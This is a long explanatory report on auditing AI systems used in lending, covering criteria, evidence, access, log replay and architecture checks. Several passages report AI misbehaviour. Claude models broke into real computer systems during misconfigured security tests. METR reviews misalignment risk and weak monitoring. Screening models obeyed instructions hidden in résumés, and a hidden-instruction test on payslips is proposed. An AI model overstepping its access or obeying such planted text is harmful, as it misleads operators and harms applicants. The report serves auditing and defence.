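# Auditing AI systems in high-impact use: architecture, decision quality and explanations

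## What is audited, and an example to follow

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against stated criteria. The auditor works from evidence and is independent of the team that built or runs the system. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, treatment or a benefit. The people affected can rarely see how the decision was made, and an audit is one way for someone else to check it on their behalf.

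Auditing is older than AI. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which auditors gather evidence by a systematic and independent process, then judge objectively how far it meets the audit criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit in almost the same terms. A criterion is a testable statement of what the system must do, with the threshold at which it fails. For example, "The lender treats applicants consistently" is too loose to test, but an auditor can test "At least 99% of stored applications get the same decision when the lender runs them again." If the system fails to meet a criterion, the auditor records the gap as a finding.

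Audits matter most for AI systems that affect important decisions. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to US federal agencies, gives a workable definition of high-impact AI. The system's output must be a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for instance, someone's civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit or employment. A bank's loan scoring meets this definition, but its spam filter does not. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), the category merged two earlier ones, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and agencies had until April 2026 to bring each such system into compliance or shut it down. The memorandum does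 not bind private lenders, but its definition fits them too.

### Testing, monitoring and certification

Developers test their own systems, and a good audit uses their results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test as a source of observations about behaviour under particular conditions. An auditor has to judge whether those observations are enough to support the claim being audited, and state the limits of that judgement. The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its images contain a given level of noise. A test that adds the noise and measures the accuracy supports the claim about noise, but doesn't show how the classifier would handle fog or blur. In lending, the development team may report excellent accuracy on last year's applicants. An auditor would want to know whether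 this year's applicants resemble them, and whether the team tested the version now in use.

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a live system by its operator, the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. The Executive Office of the President lists monitoring, testing before deployment, and review by someone in the agency who took no part in development as separate items. The weakness of monitoring is that the operator chooses what to measure. For example, a dashboard of monthly default rates will not show that refusal letters cite the wrong reasons.

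Under the ISO/IEC (2025) standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, certification, by contrast, is done by a third party who examines how an organisation manages its AI, which roughly means its policies, procedures and allocation of responsibility. Certifiers carry out audits to reach their verdict, but a lender could hold a valid certificate while its scoring model badly misjudges self-employed applicants.

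The word "assurance" has no settled meaning in AI auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for an examination of both process and technology, and uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone. The term was chosen partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for a check that a product team carries out on itself. "Assurance" can therefore mean an outside examination or a team's check of its own work. To tell which, readers need to know who did it and against what criteria.

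### Who audits, and what, how and when

Diakopoulos sorts audits by four questions: who does the work, what they audit for, how they go about it, and when.

The first question is who conducts the audit, because its independence depends on that. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish first-party audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from second-party audits, such as those of its suppliers, and third-party audits, which certifiers and regulators conduct. An operator may also hire a firm to do its internal audit, so using an outside firm does not necessarily make the audit external. An internal unit can do useful work if it has enough power and distance from the product team, but it still has a credibility problem. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety of ways organisations run internal audits, and partly to how rarely they share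 the results with outsiders.

Outside researchers often audit systems without the company's cooperation. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces their method to the 1960s, when social scientists ran studies to see whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. An early case involving a computer system concerned SABRE, which American Airlines developed for travel agents to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". Metaxa defines AI audits as being done from the outside, unlike financial audits, in which the company must hand over its records. This definition seems too narrow for a system that decides on credit.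 SABRE's rivals could see its search results, but an outsider cannot see a lender's refusals or the data behind them, so an audit of the lender has to be more like a financial audit.

An auditor's criteria may come from law, a technical standard, an ethical principle or the operator's own promises. The audit may focus on the model, the product that contains it or the way the organisation governs both. The most common way to audit a model is to give it inputs and look for patterns of error or bias in the outputs. Other methods include code review, interviews and analysis of data that users donate. The choice of method depends on the auditor's access, which can range from outputs alone to the full code, data and internal documents.

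The evidence available to an auditor depends on when the audit takes place. Before deployment, the auditor can only test the system on cases that resemble its expected use. After deployment, the auditor can examine real decisions about people on a schedule, continuously, or in response to an event such as a run of complaints. But as Verma and colleagues point out, harm can spread in the meantime, and remedies come late.

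### The model is only part of the system

A model is the component that turns inputs into an output by statistical or machine-learning methods. An AI system is the model plus everything around it that shapes a decision, including data feeds, rules, thresholds, prompts, tools and human steps. The system's architecture is its parts, what each one does, and how data and authority pass between them.

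A system can fail even when every model in it works. If software misreads an annual bonus as monthly pay, the scoring model will give a sensible answer for a much richer applicant, and no test of that model alone will expose the mistake. Other failures have nothing to do with prediction. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. This disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

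The model doesn't always have the largest effect on results, either. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models to predict default on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The combination caught six more defaults out of 1,422 than a single well-tuned model did, and cut the cost of errors by less than 2%. They concluded that the choice of threshold, the level of risk at which the lender rejects an application, affected cost more than the choice of model.

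Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. In aerospace, by contrast, auditors use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. When Davis and colleagues searched for AI audits that focus on how a system's parts are joined, they found 58 documents among 4,259, and about two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach without applying an existing one. Only three dealt with finance, so anyone auditing a lender's whole system has few examples to follow.

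### Good decisions and bad outcomes

A sound loan can default. Suppose a loan earns the lender $500 if the borrower repays and costs it $4,500 if the borrower does not. Lending breaks even at a default risk of 10%, because 0.90 × $500 and 0.10 × $4,500 both come to $450. At a risk of 4% the lender can expect to gain

0.96 × $500 − 0.04 × $4,500 = $300

on each loan. Of 1,000 such loans about 40 will go bad, and the lender was right to make those 40 as well, given what it could know. At a risk of 30% the same sum gives an expected loss of $1,000 per loan, even though seven borrowers in ten repay. A lender who makes such loans and gets its money back has been lucky.

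Decision quality is how well an organisation decides given what it could know at the time. It includes accuracy, consistency, the consequences of errors and equal treatment of different people. It also includes calibration: among applicants with an estimated default risk of 10%, about 10% should default. One bad loan is almost no evidence of any of these, so an auditor needs many cases. The lender also never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

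### Four kinds of explanation

Applicants who are refused a loan usually want a reason, which can take several forms. For example, an applicant might have an estimated default risk of 16%, when the average applicant's is 8% and the lender's limit is 10%.

An attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output: "Debts relative to income added 7 percentage points to your risk, eight months in your current job added 2, and a clean repayment record took off 1." Added to the average of 8, these numbers give 16. Data scientists tend to work with this form. Pratama and Tseng say that neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads such a list.

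Named factors are the inputs that mattered most, listed without the numbers, such as "Excessive obligations in relation to income; length of employment." Both phrases come from the sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, part of the rules of the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB. American creditors must give their principal reasons for a refusal. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must be one they actually used, and ticking the nearest item on a checklist is not enough. Named factors are often taken from an attribution. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the usual rule is to keep the few inputs with the highest numbers.

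A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, with everything else held constant: "If your monthly debt payments had been $400 instead of $900, we would have approved the loan." Ideally, the change is as small as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of an applicant who would have succeeded with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The explanation gives applicants something to act on without requiring them to understand the model. However, there may be many such changes, and an applicant can't always make the smallest one.

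A written rationale is a language model's statement, in ordinary sentences, of the reasons for its own output, such as "Your existing debts take up much of your income and you started your job recently, so we were not confident that you could manage another loan." Operators also have language models write up decisions made by other means, such as a scoring model or a set of rules, and the text looks the same to the reader.

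An accurate explanation is not always useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing under US rules. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were above the $100,000 limit. But the family also owned a home suitable to live in, which disqualified them separately. If they had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again. The model's explanation would still pass a check for faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes how the model behaves on the case in question. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, and these can disagree.

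### An invented lender

The example used here is a made-up consumer lender that receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000. Five parts of its system shape each decision and what the applicant hears about it.

| Part | What it does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | A language model extracts income, debts and employment dates from payslips and bank statements | An outside supplier |
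| Risk model | A tree-based model turns those figures and the applicant's credit record into an estimated risk of default | The lender's data team |
| Threshold | The lender refuses at an estimated risk of 10% or more | The lender's credit committee |
| Staff review | Staff look at the 12,000 applications nearest the threshold and may change the result | The lender's credit staff |
| Refusal letter | The letter names the two inputs that raised the estimate most | The lender's letter software |

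The design is ordinary. Pratama and Tseng report that models built from decision trees lead the benchmarks in credit scoring, and applying a cut-off to a score is a standard way to turn a prediction into a decision. The applicant with the 16% risk would get a letter citing debts and length of employment, and no member of staff would have looked at the case. This is usual, since staff see 12,000 of the applications and never see the other 88,000. Even if all 12,000 were refused, the threshold alone would account for 18,000 refusals a year. This is clearly a high-impact use under the federal definition.

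The lender has a diagram of the system, a set of accuracy figures and a file of 30,000 letters containing 60,000 reasons, and it believes all of them are correct. An auditor asks whether the running system matches the lender's description, whether it makes good decisions, and whether the reasons in the letters are true and useful to the people who receive them.

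## Fixing the criteria and getting the evidence

Those questions are too vague to test, so the auditor turns each one into criteria and agrees on them with the lender in writing before anyone looks at results.

### From a duty to a criterion

A duty usually begins as a phrase in a law, a contract or a company policy. To make it testable, the auditor has to decide which cases it covers, what to measure, what value counts as a failure, and which records to use. Here is one example for each part of the lender's audit.

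| | Architecture | Decisions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Human oversight must be suitable | Risk estimates must be reliable | Refusal letters must give the real reasons |
| Criterion | Staff decide at least 99% of the applications in the review group before the letter goes out | Of loans granted at an estimated risk of 8% to just under 10%, no more than 10% default | At least 98% of letters name the two inputs that raised the estimate most |
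| Evidence | Decision log and letter log, matched by application number | Stored estimates and repayment records | 400 letters picked at random, the stored inputs and a copy of the risk model |

To check the oversight criterion, the auditor compares the time of each staff decision with the time of the letter. Suppose staff decided 11,820 of the 12,000 cases (98.5%) before the letter went out. The lender fails, because 180 applicants got a letter before staff had decided their case. The auditor counted every case, so the result has no sampling error. But the criterion does not test whether staff read the file or just clicked "confirm". That needs a separate criterion, perhaps on how long they spend on each case.

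The limit of 10% for defaults comes from the lender's own arithmetic, since 10% is the risk at which a loan breaks even. Suppose the lender made 5,000 loans in this range and 575 borrowers defaulted, or 11.5%. On average each loan then brought in

0.885 × $500 − 0.115 × $4,500 = −$75.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If the true rate were 10%, the observed rate among 5,000 loans would fall within about 0.8 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. A result of 10.3% would be harder to judge, so the criterion should state in advance whether any excess over 10% is a failure or only one too large for chance to explain. The second rule is more lenient toward small lenders, because chance can produce a larger excess when there are fewer loans.

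Suppose 380 of the 400 letters name the right two inputs. That is 95%, with a margin of about two points either way, so the lender fails again. Across 30,000 letters, about 1,500 people a year would get at least one wrong reason. Before the test, the auditor has to name the method for working out how much an input raised an estimate, because different methods can rank the inputs differently. A credit officer may also turn someone down for a reason that is not among the model's inputs, and the letter software will still print two inputs. The auditor should plan to count those letters separately.

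Only the 10% threshold is derived from something else. The 99% and 98% thresholds are judgements, and a lender that sets its own threshold will tend to pick one it can meet. The auditor should record who chose each threshold and why.

### Where the duties come from

Memorandum M-25-21, from the Executive Office of the President, defines high-impact AI and sets seven minimum practices for it. The practices bind federal agencies, but they are a convenient checklist for anyone.

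| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Set out the purpose, expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and plans for reassessment, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
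| Monitoring | Look for harm, unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context |
| Training | Train the people who operate the system to interpret its output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say |

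The practices set no numerical thresholds. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level that is. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. An auditor should ask for the waivers first, because they show which practices the agency has not applied.

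The EU AI Act is more specific about records. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except when it is used to detect fraud. It puts most duties on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own risk model is both provider and deployer.

The provider must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must cover the system's purpose and version, how its software parts feed into one another, the training data, the tests and their results, the arrangements for human oversight, and changes over the system's life. The system must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them with the other records that financial law requires. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard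 or reverse its output, and stop it.

These rules help an auditor but leave gaps. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, but not for the logs of credit scoring systems. A lender could comply with a log that has too little detail to reconstruct a decision. Six months is also a short time to keep credit logs. A borrower who takes out a loan in January may not default until the following winter, and by then the lender could have deleted the estimate that the auditor wants to compare with the outcome.

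None of these duties applies to the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The duties to document a system and assess its conformity remain. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the change to delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for checking compliance.

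The amendment affects what an auditor will find. Smaller companies have simpler documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Providers must still have a plan for monitoring a system after its release, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the European Commission will now publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, instead of having to impose a binding one. According to the law firm Cooley, types of system lawfully on the market before the deadline can remain on sale without new obligations unless their design changes significantly. An auditor may therefore need an older system's record of changes to determine whether the high-risk duties apply at all.

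International standards cover part of the audit method. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard against which companies seek certification, sets requirements for managing AI. It includes controls on technical documentation and on event logs, which an organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes ways to measure how well a classification model performs. The pass mark for a lender has to come from a sector regulator, from the operator's own promises or, as with the 10%, from the consequences of being wrong, because these standards don't set one.

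### Ranking the evidence

A system is auditable to the extent that evidence on each criterion exists and an independent person can access it. Much of this depends on choices the operator made long before the audit, since nobody can log decisions retroactively. If the evidence for a criterion is missing, the auditor should report the criterion as untested, not as passed.

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

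| Evidence | At the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own tests | Invented applications sent through the live system; past cases run again | They cover only the cases the auditor chose |
| Automatic records and the system's own files | Decision logs, code, configuration, model versions | They may be incomplete, or someone may have altered them |
| Records people made at the time | Overrides by staff, appeals, incident reports, notes on where data came from | People record what they notice, and many applicants never appeal |
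| Documents about the system | Design documents, policies, the lender's own test reports | They describe what someone intended, or an older version |
| Statements to the auditor | Interviews, written answers | Memory and self-interest |

The ranking reflects how well each kind of evidence proves a claim. Interviews are poor proof, but they are often the quickest way to find out where to look. A credit officer might mention that the team "tightens up" towards the end of the quarter, which no design document would record, and the auditor can then look for this in the configuration history. Documents can also provide leads. If one gives the threshold as 10%, the auditor can read the live configuration, then submit invented applicants just above and just below that level.

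Outside reviews of AI developers have often had to rely on the kinds of evidence at the bottom of this table. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI models, used internal documents, written answers and interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw more than the public could, but most of this evidence was still Anthropic's account of itself.

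Even a careful operator can miss incidents in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

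The original search failed because it did not cover all the transcripts. An auditor of the lender can guard against this by checking that the records are complete before reading them. If the website received 100,000 applications and the decision log contains 98,600, the auditor should first ask about the missing 1,400. The auditor should also draw the sample personally from the full log, because a file of "typical cases" from the lender only shows what the lender says is typical.

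### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor may have. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal calculations, and can retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and internal test results.

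They argue against relying on black-box access because an auditor who can only query a model will miss failures that the queries don't trigger and will struggle to explain the failures they do find. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most and search for failures systematically. Retraining the model can reveal abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. An auditor can also learn which weaknesses to look for from records of how the company built the model.

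These arguments are strongest for general-purpose models, where the concern is what the model might do in a rare situation. For the lender, the records around the model matter more. The auditor can check the criteria on staff review and defaults without running the risk model. The model's weights wouldn't help with either, because they don't record when a letter was sent or who repaid.

Internals do matter for checking the refusal letters. The lender's risk model consists of decision trees, and with a copy of them the auditor can calculate exactly how much each input contributed to an estimate, under whichever attribution method the criterion names. Without a copy, the auditor would have to resubmit the application many times, changing inputs one by one and in combination, and accept an approximation. A copy also shows directly whether the model uses, say, a postcode. Black-box tests can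 show that changing the postcode changed a decision, but if 500 attempts change nothing, the postcode might still matter for another applicant.

Only black-box access lets the auditor test the whole system as it runs today, including faults nobody has documented. The auditor can submit the same payslip twice to see whether the document reader extracts the same income both times, or submit two applications that differ in a single detail.

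### Is the tested version the one in use?

Results from a copy of the model apply to the live system only if the two are the same. For parts that the lender runs itself, the usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The auditor lists every file that affects a decision, including the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the threshold setting, the reader's prompt and the letter template. The auditor then calculates the hashes for the tested copy and for the live system, on every server, and compares them.

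Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not that the live system is using them. So the auditor also sends a few hundred invented applications through both the live system and the audit copy, and compares the estimated risks to the last decimal place. The auditor repeats both checks on the last day of the audit and reads the record of releases in between, in case somebody changed the system partway through.

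This doesn't work for the document reader, which belongs to an outside supplier. The lender sends a payslip to the supplier's servers and gets figures back. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the response, and that output quality is not a reliable way to tell. A contract can require the supplier to keep to a named version and announce changes. The lender can also send the same 200 documents every week and watch for differences, which would reveal a crude substitution but might miss a subtle one.

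Cryptography offers a stronger check in principle. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the supplier to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each response showing that those weights produced it. Anthropic and its collaborators have built a prototype, FlashProve, and tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes up about 19 megabytes and can be checked in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs is much more demanding, with an overhead per processor of about 72 times compared with running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

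With that overhead, no supplier would prove every response, but an audit needs only a sample. The prototype processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip, so proofs for 400 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about an hour. The supplier must not know in advance which requests the auditor will pick, or it could use the right model only for those. FlashProve is still a prototype, and as Pogorelec notes, its developers do not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. A proof would also cover only the model, so it would not show whether the lender's prompt was badly written.

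### What a log must hold

A replay runs a stored past case through the system again to see whether the same decision comes out. It is among the best evidence an auditor can get, because it tests the system and the records together. To make it possible, the lender's log must hold, for each application:

- the documents as the applicant sent them
- the figures that the document reader extracted
- the credit record as it stood on that day
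- the version of every part, including the prompt and the threshold
- the estimated risk, without rounding
- any action by staff, with the name, time and reason
- the final decision and the text of the letter.

Operators tend not to save a copy of the applicant's credit record. The record changes from month to month, so if the log stores only a link to the credit bureau, the replay will use today's record instead of the one used in the original decision. Rounding can also hide which side of the threshold an estimate fell on. With a threshold of 10%, estimates of 9.96% and 10.04% both round to 10.0%, but the lender accepts one applicant and refuses the other.

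The lender must also keep its old versions in working order, because a log entry that names version 6 of the risk model is of little use if the data team has deleted that version.

### Replaying 25 past cases

Suppose the auditor chooses 25 of last year's applications, 15 at random and 10 from the days just after a change to the system, when mistakes are most likely. The auditor runs each case twice. The first run puts the stored figures through the risk model and the threshold, and should reproduce the old estimate exactly. The second starts from the original documents, so it also tests the document reader. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the results of this run may differ slightly even if nothing is broken. Where staff changed a result, the auditor compares the replay with the system's original result.

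| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same estimate and same decision in both runs | 21 |
| Document reader extracted a different figure, but the decision stayed the same | 2 |
| Different decision | 1 |
| Replay impossible | 1 |

In the two cases where the figure differed, the reader had extracted a different starting date for the applicant's job. The estimates changed by less than half a percentage point, which is harmless here but would matter for an applicant at 9.8%. The auditor therefore makes a note to test the reader on applicants near the threshold.

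The different decision is more serious. The log records an estimated risk of 13.1% from version 7 of the risk model, but version 7 gives this applicant 6.8%. The auditor tries version 6 and gets 13.1%. One of the lender's four servers had kept running the old model for six days after an update, while the log recorded the new version number. About 410 applications went through that server. The auditor replays all of them with version 7 and finds 23 that would have received the opposite decision, which gives the lender a list of people to contact.

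The last case came in by post, and nobody kept a scan of the payslips. The auditor asks how many other cases have the same gap. If there are 4,000 a year, no one can replay 4% of the lender's decisions from the original documents, and the report should record this as a finding about the log.

Twenty-five cases are enough to find common faults. If a fault affects one case in ten, the chance that a random 25 will include at least one is

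1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93%.

A fault that affects one case in a hundred has only a 22% chance of appearing in a sample of 25. Even 25 perfect replays would not show that the lender meets a criterion of 99% agreement, because the auditor would need 299 random cases without a mismatch to be 95% confident of that. The auditor starts with 25 so that a person can examine each case and find out why any mismatch occurred. Once the replay works, a computer can run thousands of cases overnight.

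### Closed models and confidential evidence

The lender's supplier will probably refuse to hand over its model. M-25-21 requires federal agencies without access to the source code, model or data to test in some other way, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. Querying gives better evidence because the vendor does not run the test. If the vendor has to run it, it makes sense for the auditor to send the documents without the correct answers and keep some documents back for a later round. The memorandum also encourages agencies to check that vendors are not training their systems on the test data.

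The auditor can count the document reader's errors without seeing how the model works, and that may be enough. The lender cares whether the reader extracts the right income from a payslip, and the auditor can measure that with 1,000 payslips that two people have already read by hand. The supplier's refusal matters more when the auditor needs to know why the reader fails on one employer's payslips, or whether it will fail on a format that nobody has tried.

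Suppliers and applicants both have confidential information to protect. Casper and colleagues suggest a mix of technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work with a model without taking a copy. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the lender's own machines, and leave with results but no personal files. It is harder to decide what the auditor may publish and how readers should judge a report whose evidence they cannot see.

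In a recent case from a different field, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* in August 2026 on catastrophic risks from its models, with some passages removed from the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, who had the internal version, assessed the part about models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they credited this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

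The withheld passages affected this judgement because they included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have agreed that the risk was low while placing too much trust in the monitoring. That would matter once the models improve, because their limited abilities would no longer be reassuring.

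The review itself rested on weak evidence. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which puts their evidence in the lower half of the ranking, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that no conclusion changed during its review of the text. Readers know about these terms and how Anthropic used them only because the reviewers disclosed them.

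Sixteen days later METR published work based on much wider access, including extensive non-public data. This time Anthropic did make redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could check less of the evidence behind them than in October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

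METR had negotiated terms that reduced this problem. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An auditor of the lender can ask for the same terms before starting work, when the lender still wants the audit and has not seen the results. If the supplier insists on removing the reader's error rates from the published report, the auditor can still state there that they have seen the figures, and whether the verdict would be different without them.

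## Auditing the architecture

With the terms of access agreed, the auditor starts with the architecture. Finding out what the parts are and how they behave takes seven steps:

1. Obtain the architecture as the operator documents it.
2. Recover the architecture as it runs, from configuration, network calls and logs.
3. List the differences.
4. Follow a few real cases from application to letter.
5. Question each part, including the people.
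6. Make each part fail and see what happens.
7. Check how the operator approves and reverses changes.

### Comparing the diagram with the running system

The auditor asks the lender for its diagram, its list of data feeds and suppliers, and the name of the person responsible for each part. These documents are often out of date. *ArchAgent* (2026), which presents a tool for working out the structure of old software, attributes this to changing requirements and ad hoc modifications.

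Some statements in such documents are less reliable than others. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked the notes that developers write to tell AI coding agents how a project is built. Across 3,346 open-source projects, it estimates that only 2.2% of statements about file and folder locations were wrong. But of 184 rules about which parts may use which, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day someone wrote the rule, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often described the architecture the team wanted. A lender's documents may be more or less accurate, but it seems sensible to be most suspicious of claims that something never happens, such as "The risk model never receives the applicant's postcode."

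To establish how the system runs in practice, the auditor needs several sources, because each is incomplete. Configuration files show which programs, models and thresholds the lender has set up, but not which ones it uses. Records of network calls show which programs exchange data, but not what happens inside them. Logs show the path of each application, but only the events that a developer chose to record. The auditor also reads the code that prepares the model's inputs, and examines at least a full quarter of activity, since some jobs run only at the end of a month or quarter.

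A language model can speed this up by drafting the recovered diagram, but *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026), a study of robot software, warns that an unconstrained model may include parts that don't exist. The auditor should be able to trace every box and arrow to a line of configuration, a network record or a log entry.

Software engineers have a standard way to compare the two versions, called a reflexion model. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) explains that this method needs the intended architecture, a set of facts about the implementation, and a mapping between them. The mapping is necessary because names differ. The lender's diagram has one box called "risk model", while its servers run three programs with other names. Once the auditor has matched the programs to the boxes, every part is either in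 both versions, only in the running system, or only in the diagram.

At the lender, the comparison might produce this list:

| Diagram | Running system |
|---|---|
| The document reader's figures go straight to the risk model | A script between them fills in any blank field |
| The threshold is 10% for everyone | It is 9% for applicants from one price-comparison website |
| Staff decide every application in the review group | The queue releases any application that has waited ten days, and the letter goes out |
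| The data team gets an alert when the reader fails | Nobody ever connected the alert |

The ten-day rule explains the 180 letters that went out before staff had decided. An auditor who looks only for unlisted parts will not notice that the alert, a listed safeguard, is missing.

### Following cases from application to letter

Next, the auditor takes about ten past applications and traces each through every part of the system. At each handover, the auditor records what went in, what came out, which version produced the output and who could have changed the result. The trace shows what happened to a case at the time, including anything staff did, whereas a replay shows how the system handles the case now.

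The auditor should choose varied cases: a clear approval, a clear refusal, one just above the threshold, one just below it, one that staff overturned, one that arrived by post, one from a day when something broke, and one that led to an appeal. Unusual cases are more likely to take a path the diagram leaves out. A trace can also show that two teams have different understandings of who does what. For example, the data team may believe credit staff check the reader's figures, while credit staff believe the figures have already been checked.

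### Questions for each part

The auditor then questions each part and backs up the answers with a test.

| Subject | Question | Test at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds and default values | What does the system use when a figure is missing? | Count how often each exact income appears in the log |
| Model and prompt versions | Which versions are live, and on which servers? | Compare the files on every server |
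| Retrieved documents | What does the model look up, and who can edit it? | Check the edition of the payslip guide that the reader consults |
| Thresholds | Does everyone face the same one? | Submit identical applicants through each website and branch |
| Fallbacks | What takes over when a part is unavailable? | Disconnect the credit bureau in a test copy |
| Tool permissions | What can the model do besides return an answer? | Hide an instruction in an invented payslip |
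| Logging | Can a decision happen without a record? | Match letters to log entries |
| Power to stop | Who can halt automatic decisions, and how fast? | Hold a drill |

The test with the hidden instruction matters because a language model receives both its instructions and the applicant's documents as text. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited a résumé-screening system with four language models and 210 résumés. They tried to change decisions through requests from employees with no authority to make exceptions and through instructions inside the résumés. Without controls, the models complied with about 65% of the employees' requests and about 96% of the instructions in résumés. Stating who had permission to do what and marking the résumé as evidence could cut these rates to 1% and below 6%, respectively, though the effect varied between models. Even 6% is a lot for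 a lender with 100,000 applicants, so the software around the model should enforce the permissions too. If the model that reads the documents can only return figures, a hidden instruction might make it report a false income but can't make it approve a loan.

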